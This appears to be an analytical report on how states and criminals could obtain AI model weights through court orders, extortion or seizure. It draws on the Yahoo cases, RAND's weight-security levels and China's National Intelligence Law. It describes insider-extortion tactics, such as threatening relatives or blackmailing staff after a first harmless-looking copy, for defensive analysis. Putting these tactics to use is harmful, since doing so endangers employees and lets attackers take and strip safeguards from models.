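# Legal compulsion and physical coercion as ways to obtain AI model weights

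## How secrets are taken without hacking

An attacker can get a well-guarded digital secret by pressuring someone with access to hand it over, through a court order or a threat of prison or violence, instead of breaking into the computer that holds it. This method takes no technical skill, and both states and criminals use it. It matters for AI because a trained model exists as a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with a copy of the file can run the model.

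Yahoo has lost the same kind of record by both methods. *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo*, a 2017 U.S. Department of Justice press release about an indictment, describes the break-in as prosecutors allege it happened. Two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, protected and paid a hacker, Alexsey Belan, who copied at least part of Yahoo's user database in late 2014. The database held names, phone numbers and recovery addresses for more than 500 million accounts, plus information for forging login cookies, the small files that keep a browser signed in. The group used forged cookies to get into at least 6,500 mail accounts, and it kept its access to Yahoo's network until September 2016.

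In 2004 the Beijing State Security Bureau obtained a user's account data from Yahoo by asking for it. The bureau sent Yahoo's Beijing office a one-page *Notice of Evidence Collection* (2004) requesting the account's registration details, login times, IP addresses and two months of email, and the office complied. The Dui Hua Foundation, a human-rights group in San Francisco, examined the notice and believes it is authentic. The foundation's *Police Document Sheds Additional Light on Shi Tao Case* (2007) reports that the data became evidence at the trial of the user, a journalist called Shi Tao. A court in Hunan sentenced him to ten years in prison for sending a foreign website details of a secret government memorandum.

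The FSB officers needed a skilled hacker and a forging technique, while the Beijing bureau needed a seal and an office within its own city. Neither episode involved AI, but the same difference applies to any secret a company stores on computers.

### What model weights are, and why one copy is enough

To build a large AI model, a developer chooses a structure, called the architecture, and then runs enormous amounts of text or other data through it while a program adjusts billions of numbers called weights. (Strictly, some of them are "biases", but the American research organisation RAND (2024) calls them all weights in its report on protecting them, as does nearly everyone else.) Almost all the expense lies in finding the right values. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. *Certified Safe*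 (2024), a proposal for regulating such models, notes that the result of training amounts to a single computer file, and getting hold of that file is as good as having done the training.

Someone with the file also needs the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a capable thief might infer the architecture from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes what the thief then has as "immediate, deployable capability", with no further research to do.

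The owner cannot recall a copy of the weights, and nothing is visibly missing because the original stays in place. The developer's rules also don't reliably apply to the copy. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), many safeguards are in the weights or in layers close to them, and whoever obtains the weights could remove those safeguards and pass the altered model on.

Whether anyone has yet stolen a leading model in this way depends on what counts as theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identified no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. Two years earlier, RAND counted at least one model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly while among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. Both statements can be true because a leak is not necessarily a theft. Neither source gives an example of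 someone obtaining a frontier model's weights through a government order or a threat. The evidence on such pressure comes mostly from cases about user data, encryption keys and control over access, so applying it to weights means reasoning by analogy.

Model weights take up far more space than secrets such as passwords or training methods, and this affects how pressure works. RAND expected frontier models to take up terabytes, which it thought would help defenders because large transfers are easier to notice or block. Sending two terabytes through a covert connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 44 hours. A person under pressure can reveal a password or explain a training method from memory, but cannot recite a model's weights. An attacker who targets an individual therefore has to find someone who can make the system produce a copy, and get that person to do it. An order to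 the company removes this difficulty, since the company's own engineers can write the file to a disk.

Ordinary access controls do little to stop legal compulsion or physical coercion. Suppose an engineer's job includes moving weights between two computing clusters, and a man threatens to hurt her son unless she makes an extra copy. She signs in at her desk with her own account and security key. The system checks her identity and permissions and finds both in order. Encryption doesn't stop her, because decrypting the file is part of her job. Security specialists call her an insider, a person with authorised access who uses it for an attacker, willingly or under pressure.

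RAND lists this method as "extortion" and does not consider it limited to powerful states. Even a minor criminal can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them, or target their friends and family instead. Attackers also create leverage by persuading an employee to copy one harmless-looking file, then telling them that this was a serious offence and threatening to report it unless they keep copying. A developer can reduce the number of people exposed to such threats, since most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the full weights, but it cannot easily reduce that number to zero.

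### Four questions about any act of pressure

Legal compulsion is a state's demand, backed by penalties in its law, that a person or organisation hand over, unlock, build or stop something. Coercion is pressure on a person, or on people close to them, through threats of harm outside ordinary legal process. For either method, it helps to ask whom the attacker is pressuring, what the penalty for refusing is, what the attacker wants, and how far the attacker's power reaches.

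The target may be an organisation, an employee, a relative of an employee, or the owner of a building where the hardware stands. A demand may be addressed to one of these and put another at risk. The 2004 notice went to Yahoo's Beijing office, but the people at risk were its staff. Callahan (2006), in *Testimony of Michael Callahan*, told a congressional hearing as Yahoo's general counsel that a refusal could have brought criminal charges and imprisonment. The following year Callahan (2007), in *Testimony of Michael J. Callahan*, said he could not ask local employees to resist lawful demands and put their own freedom at risk. He also said he first heard of the matter from press reports in September 2005, nearly seventeen months after the date on the notice, because the Beijing office had dealt with it alone. If a developer's foreign office could copy weights, a handful of local staff might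 decide whether to hand them over, and headquarters might find out only later.

Penalties range from fines to prison to physical injury, and they work differently on companies and on people. *U.S. threatened Yahoo with daily fine if it did not comply* (Yost, 2014) reported from newly unsealed court papers that in 2008 the US government had sought to fine Yahoo $250,000 a day unless it surrendered users' online information to a surveillance programme. The daily fine was to double each week, according to DW's *US threatened Yahoo fines on emails* (2014). The total would have passed $110 million after six weeks, which is more than GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, and reached about $1.8 billion after ten. Yahoo fought the demand in a secret court, appealed, and lost. A company can weigh a flat fine against the value of what it is protecting, but it cannot do that for long when the fine keeps doubling.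 An employee facing prison cannot make that comparison in money at all.

An attacker may demand a copy of the weights, a key, a new capability, silence or a shutdown. A copy gives the attacker the weights immediately. A key does so only if the attacker also has, or can get, the encrypted file. A new capability, such as permanent access to the storage system, could expose every later model as well as the current one. Silence hides the other demands. For example, the public learned the outlines of Yahoo's 2008 legal fight only in 2014. A shutdown order delivers no weights, though it does show who controls the machines.

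Finally, a state's jurisdictional reach consists of the people, companies, devices and buildings on which it can enforce its demands. The home state is the one where a developer is based, and a host state is any other where the developer keeps staff, hardware or copies of weights. For Yahoo, the United States was the home state and China a host state. Callahan described the options in a host state as "comply with Chinese law, or leave". Leaving can mean giving up control of what stays behind. In October 2005 Yahoo merged its Chinese business into Alibaba, a Chinese company. It kept one of four board seats and no day-to-day control, so it could only make its wishes known about government demands for user data. Had the business held model weights, the merger would have left them in Chinese jurisdiction with less supervision by Yahoo. A criminal's reach extends as far as he, or someone he can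 pay, can credibly carry out a threat.

### Where law shades into coercion

Legal compulsion differs from coercion in its process, not its severity. Ten years in prison under a published statute is legal compulsion, while a threat to smash a car window is coercion. In some cases, the process exists in form but has little substance.

The 2004 notice is one of them. It has a serial number and a seal, and it cites Article 45 of China's Criminal Procedure Law. Dui Hua's staff called it essentially a standardised search warrant. It names no penalty for refusal. The only clue to the gravity of the affair is that the case concerned state secrets, and Callahan, relying on lawyers who knew Chinese law, called the state-secrets law vague and broad, with a scope that takes in the economy and science and technology as well as military matters. A clerk in Beijing who thought of refusing could not have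 read off from the text what would happen next. A vague law leaves that choice to officials, and the fear it causes may do more than any clause in it. (Callahan had told Congress in 2006 that Yahoo knew nothing about the nature of the investigation, and in 2007 he apologised for not having corrected this once he learned that the notice mentioned state secrets.)

Detention makes it even harder to separate legal compulsion from coercion. Police may arrest an engineer on a tax charge and imply that they will drop it if she provides a password. Each step may be lawful, but no law connects the tax charge to the password. Criminals, who have no legal authority, also use the threat of lawful prosecution when they threaten to report an employee for an earlier copy that seemed harmless.

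A workable rule is to call it legal compulsion when officials make a formal demand under a named law, and coercion when the threat or detention has no stated legal connection with what the attacker wants. By that rule, the Beijing notice is legal compulsion, and the tax arrest and the blackmail are coercion. The rule does not test whether a demand is fair. One could also test whether the target can contest the demand, but that is a matter of degree even in a state with strong courts. In 2008, for example, the US government argued that the surveillance court had been wrong to let Yahoo bring a challenge at all.

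### Why this power differs from hacking skill

Someone who can break into one company's servers has a fair chance against a similar company in another country, but the power to compel exists only between a particular attacker and a particular target. Beijing's bureau could press Yahoo because Yahoo had an office in Beijing. The same demand would have had no force against a firm with no staff, property or customers in China. A developer can therefore raise or lower its exposure to a given state by choosing where to open offices, hire people and put machines, without changing any code.

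A legal power can still be used after it is exposed, whereas defenders who find a technical flaw can usually close it for everyone. Belan's group lost its access to Yahoo's network in 2016. By contrast, Dui Hua noted that Chinese police had obtained user information from Yahoo in Beijing about three other dissidents before Shi Tao, and Callahan testified in 2006, after the affair had reached the newspapers, that companies in China still had to comply. Orders and threats do have drawbacks that a quiet break-in avoids. At least one person on the other side learns what the attacker is after, a company may go to court, and a frightened employee may go to the police. RAND adds that attackers can reduce this last risk by pretending to be somebody else.

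A country's skill at hacking is also poor evidence of its power to compel, and vice versa. *Encryption Workarounds* (Kerr and Schneier, 2018), a law-review article on how investigators get past encryption, treats compelling someone to hand over the key and exploiting a flaw as separate routes. Schneier writes in *New Paper on Encryption Workarounds* that no route always works, none can always be ruled out, and they require different resources, so some need few enough that many agencies can use them often. A country with almost no hackers may have a large data centre on its territory that its police can enter. Even excellent hackers may have to break in if their country has no hold over anyone at the firm it is targeting.

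The two kinds of power can also be combined. Belan had escaped to Russia after an arrest in Europe, and Interpol had circulated a request for his detention. According to the indictment, the FSB officers could have acted on the request but instead used him to hack Yahoo. They had access to his skill because he was living within their jurisdiction.

Which documented methods of legal compulsion, threat and seizure could be used to obtain an AI model's weights, and which defences would work against them? Security frameworks for weights rank attackers mainly on one scale of capability. How should they treat an adversary whose power comes from jurisdiction or physical force?

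## What AI weight security frameworks say about coercion and legal orders

Much of the vocabulary for describing how well a developer guards its weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report cited above for training costs and file sizes. The report sorts attackers into five classes, lists 38 ways of stealing weights, scores each class on each method, and defines five levels of protection to match. Its list includes threats against staff, leverage over a company, and armed force, but not court orders or other legal demands.

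This is partly because Nevo and colleagues were writing about measures that developers can take themselves, and they left government action out of scope. They relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts, and their breakdown of these experts has no category for lawyers. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, twelve were information-security specialists from government or industry, four were independent AI experts who had once worked at such companies, and two specialised in insider threats.

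A method could get onto the list if there was evidence that somebody had used it successfully against a real digital system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that never became public. The notice that the Beijing State Security Bureau sent to Yahoo in 2004 seems to meet the first criterion, if a lawful demand counts as an attack.

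### One scale for all attackers

The five classes describe operations of roughly the following sizes. OC1 is what one person with limited security expertise could do in several days with up to $1,000. OC2 is one broadly capable person working for several weeks with up to $10,000. OC3 is ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. OC4 is 100 people with a mix of skills, including human intelligence and physical operations, working for a year with up to $10 million. OC5 is 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public. OC4 and OC5 operations also have state resources behind them.

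Nevo and colleagues call these classes "monotonic", meaning that each one by definition includes the capacities of all those below it. They know this is a simplification. Attackers differ in money, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access, and the report combines these into a single scale to allow a rough comparison. Readers are meant to pick the class that fits best and adjust their defences where a particular attacker departs from it.

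Insiders already fit badly in OC3, which also contains criminal syndicates, because an insider may have very little money or hacking skill but a great deal of access. Nevo and colleagues group insiders with syndicates because robust defence against either takes about the same investment, and the protections they recommend for that level combine the measures needed against both.

The only reference to law in the definitions is that operations at OC4 and OC5 have "access to state resources such as legal cover", along with things like the interception of communications. Legal cover ordinarily means protection for the people who carry out an operation, which is different from the power to order the target to cooperate. That power does not grow with the size of the budget, and the Beijing bureau exercised it with a one-page form.

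### Scores for threats, leverage and force

For each pairing of class and method, the report gives a feasibility score from 1 to 5. These are the scores for the six methods closest to legal compulsion and coercion:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Organisational leverage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Organisationally approved access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
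| Physical access to devices in other locations | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80. A single extortion attempt by a criminal syndicate therefore has an estimated 60 to 80 percent chance of working.

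In these scores, an attack works if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several more steps remain. The probability also accounts for whether the attacker would go ahead, given the cost and the risk. The victim is an average technology company with only the protections of the lowest security level, SL1: standard access controls, multi-factor sign-in, commercial security products, and basic security training for new staff. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how well extortion would work against a developer that has spent heavily on controls over its employees.

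A score of 1 doesn't make a method safe to ignore, either. An amateur's threat that works one time in twenty would fall well inside the lowest band, but if twenty amateurs try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Nevo and colleagues also note that where many attempts are likely, the combined risk is higher than the score for one attempt.

The extortion row is also odd because its score jumps from 1 to 4 between OC2 and OC3, although even a minor criminal can make such threats, as Nevo and colleagues point out. Two things could explain the jump. The score reflects the most capable actor in each class, and a gang can keep up a threat for longer than a lone hacker can. A threat may also be easy to make and still fail to get anyone closer to the weights. But the bottom classes differ mostly in information-security skill, time and money, and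 someone threatening an engineer with a knife needs very little of these. That person would rank at the bottom of the scale but might frighten the engineer as effectively as a syndicate could.

The extortion vector also combines legal pressure with criminal threats. Nevo and colleagues define it to cover threats of physical, financial and legal harm, and their examples of leverage include both a knife and a state's ability to jail people. The threat of prison under a published statute therefore gets the same score as a threat of murder. The score doesn't reflect differences such as whether the target can appeal or go to the police.

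Differences of one point in the table deserve little weight, because the scores are rounded, approximate averages and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their opinions varied widely on physical access and on methods that work through people. They also disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower classes, so the scores most relevant to state pressure are among the least settled.

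### Where a legal order would fit

The entry closest to a court order is "organisationally approved access", in which some or all of a company's executives knowingly cooperate. In the description, the attacker pays them for access, often covertly. But the only example is one of legal power, the Carnivore wiretap tool, which the FBI used with court authorisation in the late 1990s and early 2000s to monitor internet traffic. The entry does not indicate how likely a company is to comply when refusal means a fine or prison.

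"Organisational leverage" also comes close to covering legal compulsion. The attacker builds financial or legal leverage over the company, such as through an innocent-looking investment that is later used to force the company to give access. In the accompanying example, the U.S. Justice Department accused the Chinese company Huawei of using legitimate business with American firms to steal trade secrets, which involves no legal order. Nevo and colleagues mention legal compulsion outright in one other place, their introduction to supply chain attacks. They note there that governments may require a supplier by law to undermine its own products, but they don't discuss such orders against the developer itself.

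Near the end of their chapter on attack methods, Nevo and colleagues warn that most of their analysis of states assumes a foreign nation trying to copy the weights in secret. They write that companies based in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic cyber or physical operations will have a "significantly harder time securing their weights than our discussion implies".

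That assumption affects the scores. Military takeover, for example, scores 1 at OC4 and 2 at OC5. The report describes it as not too difficult for a state's forces, but lists enormous cost and likely serious retaliation as drawbacks. Since the scores include willingness, fear of retaliation presumably lowers them. A government that sends soldiers into a data centre on its own territory has less reason to fear a foreign army's response, so the scores are probably too low for that case.

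A single score for approved access also averages over companies in very different situations. A score of 3 at OC4 means that a state of that class has roughly even odds of succeeding against an arbitrary company. The odds may be much better if the state can jail the company's local staff, but its orders have no force against a company beyond its jurisdictional reach. A higher class also does not always mean more legal power. An OC5 state may be unable to serve an order that a small host state, with hackers no better than OC2, can serve quickly.

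Read literally, the warning covers only part of the problem. It applies to the country where a company is based, not to a host state where the company merely has an office or rents servers. It covers cyber and physical operations but does not mention legal demands. It also requires a history of such operations, which excludes a government using them for the first time.

### Protection for staff at each security level

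The five security levels mirror the classes. A system at SL1 can likely thwart OC1, and so on up to SL5, where one could plausibly claim that a system would thwart most OC5 operations. In principle, a defence against a method belongs at the lowest level whose matching class scores above 1 on that method. Extortion scores 4 at OC3, so by that rule defences against it should start at SL3.

SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, and Nevo and colleagues call them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 cuts the number of people who can reach the weights, requires them to use software that makes copying difficult, and introduces multi-party authorisation. It also adds an insider threat programme, with background checks for every employee and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or sensitive systems. These measures limit what a frightened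 employee could hand over, whatever the reason for the fear.

The same programme recommends telling staff that the company will aggressively prosecute any tampering with sensitive files, including tampering through negligence. This may deter thieves, but unless employees have a safe way to confess, it could also strengthen a blackmailer's hold over someone the blackmailer has already tricked into copying a file. SL3 calls for clear reporting channels for suspicious approaches, but Nevo and colleagues do not discuss whether someone who has already made a mistake could use them without punishment.

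Only at SL5 should senior officials and everyone with access to sensitive material receive physical protection, such as security guards, counterintelligence support, and other help that makes them less likely to face threats or extortion. The scores rate a syndicate's threat as likely to work, yet guards are not recommended until two levels above SL3, the level meant to stop such groups. Nevo and colleagues say they assigned measures through repeated consultation and not by strict formula, which may explain the gap. Personal guards are also expensive. The SL5 measure does not include relatives, although the extortion entry lists friends and family as possible targets.

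A legal order would create problems for two SL4 rules. The first is a clear policy that third parties may never have access to the weights. A company that received a valid order for a copy would have to break either this policy or the law, and the benchmark has no guidance on which. The second is a procedure for employees to report suspected illegitimate access, including to someone outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior official is involved. This works well when the official has taken a bribe from a foreign service, but it is no use when the official is complying with a secret order from the government that the employee would report to.

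The FBI example is part of a pattern of home-state involvement in company security. SL4 calls for support from counterintelligence agencies, where possible, in checking the reliability of people with direct access to weights. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to what the U.S. government requires for top-secret information. It also limits software and hardware to what the company makes itself or what a highly reliable source, such as the national security community, supplies or recommends. Nevo and colleagues expect that companies will probably need that community's help to implement every SL5 measure. As protection against foreign states rises, the home state is likely to become more deeply involved. This is a reasonable trade if the home state is a reliable ally, but if it wants the weights itself, some of the people who know the most about the company's defences may be working for the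 adversary.

According to the same report, no developer could reach SL5 in 2024, and the critical measures for stopping the most capable attackers might take about five years to develop and deploy. Some of the experts thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### Algorithmic insights and the emphasis on people

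In 2026, RAND extended the scheme to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker classes word for word and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which supplement the levels for weights. A developer may choose, for example, the fourth level for its weights and the second for its insights. They identified 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories, using a workshop with 20 experts in May 2025, a literature search and follow-up interviews.

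Because an insight can be small enough to explain over dinner, the emphasis is much more on people. The experts consistently ranked human intelligence as their top concern, and rated it and other non-cyber risks as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. This conflicts less than it seems to with the 2024 table, which puts an amateur's chance of successful extortion in the lowest band, because the experts stressed employees who reveal information by accident, in casual conversation or at conferences. Their concern about accidental disclosure is not evidence about coercion.

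The 2026 list keeps extortion, organisational leverage, armed break-in and military takeover, and adds seduction, former employees and drawing out information in conversation to the human methods. It drops organisationally approved access, the only entry in the older framework that had a court-authorised example. This may be because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count only acquisition "without authorization", and a handover that executives have approved under a legal order is arguably authorised. If so, the newer framework covers legal compulsion even less than the older one did.

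At ISL4 and ISL5, the likely measures include government-standard vetting of personnel and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Restricting travel is unusual among the measures in either framework because it changes which governments can reach a person, whether or not RAND intended this. Compartmentalisation, the main principle of the insight levels, also helps against coercion because someone who knows only one part of a method cannot be forced to reveal the rest.

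### Company policies that rely on attacker classes

RAND created its levels partly because of developers' own safety policies. In 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework. Both commit the company to safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities and risks. Nevo and colleagues observed that such policies often define their levels by the attackers a model should be safe from, but did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. The RAND levels offered a rough blueprint for those plans. The observation applies to the 2023 texts, which both companies have since revised.

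Defining requirements by attacker class gives regulators a shared scale for comparing developers. General security frameworks, such as the one from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, have moved towards letting each organisation set its own requirements, and Nevo and colleagues worried that companies would then reach wildly different ideas of robust security. But a shared scale can miss differences in exposure to legal orders. Two developers with the same software, guards and staff screening could both meet SL3 on the RAND scale, even if one kept a copy of its weights in a country whose police could order local engineers to hand it over.

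## China's National Intelligence Law

Western governments usually cite the National Intelligence Law when they warn that Beijing could force a company to spy. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed the law on 27 June 2017 and amended it in April 2018. Most of the argument concerns one sentence in Article 7, which Tanner (2017), in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, translates to mean that any organisation or citizen "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law". The article also requires them to keep secret whatever they learn about that work.

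### What the law allows officials to do

Article 14 builds on the general duty by letting intelligence agencies approach particular people for support. In Tanner's translation, the agencies "may demand" this support, while the translation in the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* uses "request". The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either, so how much choice the recipient seems to have in English depends partly on the translator.

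Intelligence officials can also take materials themselves. Under Article 16 they may, with the required approval and identification, enter restricted places, question people, and read or take files, materials and items. Article 17 lets them use or requisition communications equipment, vehicles and buildings, and install their own equipment there, provided they return everything afterwards and pay for any loss. If they judged a model relevant to their work, these two articles would cover both its weights on a server in Shanghai and the building that houses the server.

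Article 10 has the agencies work abroad as well as at home, and Article 18 lets them ask customs and border posts to waive inspections. An officer carrying a disk across the Chinese border could therefore pass unchecked. (Searches of ordinary travellers' devices rest on other powers.)

The penalties are mild on paper. Under the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), someone who obstructs intelligence work risks a warning, up to fifteen days in detention, or a recommendation that their employer dismiss them, and may be prosecuted if the obstruction amounts to a crime. The law sets no fine for companies, let alone a doubling daily fine like the one the US government sought against Yahoo in 2008. To encourage cooperation, Article 9 provides rewards, Article 23 promises protection to helpers and their close relatives if someone threatens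 them, and Article 25 promises compensation for property they lose by helping.

Several clauses limit the agencies. They must act according to law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations (Article 8). They may not exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets (Article 19). Anyone may report abuses, and nobody may retaliate against a person who does (Article 27). But the ban on disclosing trade secrets does not stop officials from acquiring them. Tanner also found no procedure for suspending an improper demand or suing over one, and thought that companies might have to complain to the agency that made the demand.

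### Duties in related laws

Other statutes, some of them older, impose similar duties. The National Security Law of 2015 requires citizens and organisations to give "necessary support and assistance" to state security, police and military bodies, according to the legal website China Justice Observer. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires network operators to cooperate with the police and state security. Tanner thought it could be the heavier burden for companies because it gives officials much more specific access to corporate networks, including proprietary code. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security officers, after internal approval, obtain data for a criminal or national-security investigation.

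The Counter-Espionage Law has the plainest wording. When state security officers investigate espionage, people and organisations must answer truthfully and may not refuse. The 2023 revision widened the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to include "any other document, data, material or article" related to national security (China Daily, *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China*, 2023). *Safeguarding Our Future*, a 2023 bulletin from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, warns that the law's undefined terms could cover almost anything.

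If officers asked an engineer in a foreign developer's China office for a copy of some weights, and she wanted to warn headquarters, she would have to consider the secrecy duty in Article 7 and perhaps also whether her message was "data" related to national security. Even before either provision existed, Yahoo's headquarters learned of the Shi Tao demand only from the press.

### Does the law create a duty to spy?

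Tanner thinks the 2017 law moved from defence to offence, because it obliges people to help China collect intelligence, whereas the older Counter-Espionage Law obliged them to help stop spying against China. He points out that the 2017 law does not authorise anyone to refuse a question or a demand for access. It punishes "obstruction", but it is unclear whether simply declining to help counts.

Tanner also compared the final text with a draft published in May 2017. The draft listed "enterprises" among those who must help, and he took the removal of that word as a softening. *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), by the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, draws the opposite conclusion, describing the edit as replacing a specific list with the catch-all word "organisations". The disagreement has little practical effect for a technology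 company, since a company is an organisation in any ordinary sense and officials could approach its staff as citizens anyway.

Some commentators claim much more than the law's text supports. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, says that the law requires all Chinese people everywhere to become intelligence collectors, and recommends treating every Chinese citizen and company as a potential collector. But a duty to assist agencies is narrower than a duty to go out and steal things, and Article 14 applies when an agency has asked for something.

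Defenders of the law point to the words "according to law". The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* (2019) replies to one of them, Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University, who had argued in the *Financial Times* that intelligence work must be defensive. Jeremy Daum made a more cautious argument for China Law Translate in 2024, doubting that the drafters meant Article 7 to require active help in gathering information. Article 11, which most clearly describes what the agencies collect, concerns activities that foreign bodies carry out or support and that endanger China's security or interests. On this reading, an American company's weights fit poorly, because they are not information about such activities. But under Article 2 intelligence work also serves economic and social development, and an official who wanted the weights would presumably cite that article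 first.

The fullest case for limits is a 37-page opinion by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, commissioned the opinion and submitted it in May 2018 to the US Federal Communications Commission, which was considering restrictions on the company's equipment. Yang (2019), *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, presents four of the opinion's claims alongside other lawyers' replies.

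Zhong Lun's first claim was that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to order Huawei to build a backdoor, a hidden route into its equipment. The statutes indeed never mention backdoors. Lester Ross, a partner at the firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called the argument "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate. Wang Congwei, a partner at another firm in Beijing, said that Huawei could not refuse to cooperate with national-security investigations. A duty to cooperate matters more for weights than for telecoms equipment, because weights already exist as a file and a company would not have to build anything new to hand them over.

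Second, the opinion relied on the clauses protecting companies' lawful interests. A partner at another Chinese firm, who asked not to be named, told Yang that no company had tested those clauses by refusing to help, and that China "does not have such a litigation path". The opinion's fourth claim was that officials may demand help only for clear and specific counter-espionage goals. Yang answered that China has interpreted national security broadly enough to investigate charity workers and Chinese employees of foreign media.

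The third claim, that the law does not reach Huawei's subsidiaries and staff outside China, is the most important one for weights stored abroad. Mannheimer Swartling disagreed, and gave three routes by which Beijing could reach a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese group:

1. The law has no geographical limit, so an authority could claim jurisdiction over the whole group on the ground that its headquarters are in China.
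2. Any Chinese citizens among the subsidiary's directors and staff would have duties of their own.
3. The parent company is certainly subject to the law, and it can instruct the subsidiary or replace its managers.

The last route doesn't depend on Chinese law applying abroad, because an owner can give orders to the company it owns even if Zhong Lun is right about jurisdiction. Mannheimer Swartling worked from an English translation and did not try to interpret the law as a Chinese court would, which limits its analysis. China's government said in 2019 that it asks its companies to obey local law when abroad, but that is a statement of policy, which a company could hardly enforce against an intelligence agency.

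### Leverage outside the text

Several critics of the opinion think the wording matters little. Donald Clarke, an American professor of Chinese law, wrote a long rebuttal, excerpted in *Huawei - Taking a Fall, Hoping for a Call*. He noted that the opinion leaves out what provincial and local governments might demand, and argued that the state has many ways to press a company besides criminal prosecution. Paul Haswell, a lawyer in Hong Kong, told Yang that the question of territory was a "red herring", because anyone who refuses the state will face consequences, legal or otherwise. Tom's Hardware's *China Could Force Huawei to Hand Over Data, Say Experts* quotes the researcher Martin Thorley, who said that someone at Huawei would need "bravery bordering on recklessness" to oppose a serious Party request.

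Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, makes the same point about individuals. Chinese citizens had to help the intelligence services before the 2017 law, and the obligation comes more from power relations and custom than from any statute. A foreign passport does not protect someone who has relatives or property in China. Daum, who reads the law narrowly, also thought a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist.

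Huawei told the British parliament that the London firm Clifford Chance had reviewed the Zhong Lun opinion, but the review carried a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law. *Lawfare by proxy*, a paper from the Czech research project Sinopsis, attacked the opinion's independence because one of its two authors was a Communist Party member and Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk disbarment and prison. Party membership doesn't make a legal argument wrong. The risk of disbarment is a better reason to doubt the opinion, though it did not stop Wang from contradicting Huawei's position under his own name.

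If practice matters this much, a developer would do better to ask whether Chinese officials can reach anyone able to copy the weights, and what they could threaten that person with. Having its lawyers settle what Article 7 means would help little.

### What is known about its use

The best-documented demands, those on Yahoo, predate the law. Yang reported that foreign and Chinese technology companies routinely receive such demands, and that none had publicly resisted one except by leaving China. The Government of Canada's 2018 paper, published by its intelligence service, likewise concluded that the law mostly gives official approval to practices observers had long known about, such as compelling citizens to cooperate and commandeering transport.

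The claim that Beijing has used the law to make a company spy abroad rests on inference. The Federal Communications Commission rejected Huawei's narrow reading of the law in 2020, according to Daily Journal's *FCC Designates Huawei As National Security Threat* (2020), partly because of the company's close ties to the Chinese government. The commission did not need proof of an order, because it was judging a risk. American carriers could then no longer spend money from a federal subsidy fund on Huawei equipment. The Heritage Foundation's *Don’t Be Fooled by Charm Campaign* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the US had intelligence showing Huawei could keep unauthorised access to mobile networks. If true, that shows the company had the ability, but not whether an official had asked for the access.

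Mulligan and Linebaugh's *Huawei and U.S. Law*, a 2021 report for the US Congress, describes a similar dispute. Officials assert that Beijing can force Huawei to share information, Huawei denies that its products are a threat, and outside analysts have not reached a consensus.

The lack of a published order is weak evidence about how many the agencies issue, because outsiders would probably see none in any case. Article 7 forbids recipients to disclose orders, and they have no route to court, so there are no filings for a judge to unseal later, as there were in Yahoo's American case.

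### The 2021 rule on software flaws

One Chinese rule compels companies to hand over information that can be used for hacking. Since September 2021, companies that make network products have had to report security flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of the flaws. ODNI describes the rule as covering every company with a stake in China, and warns that the authorities may be able to exploit flaws before the public knows about them. ODNI slightly overstates the rule when it says that nobody may share a flaw overseas until the authorities have assessed it, because a researcher may inform the product's maker, even a foreign one.

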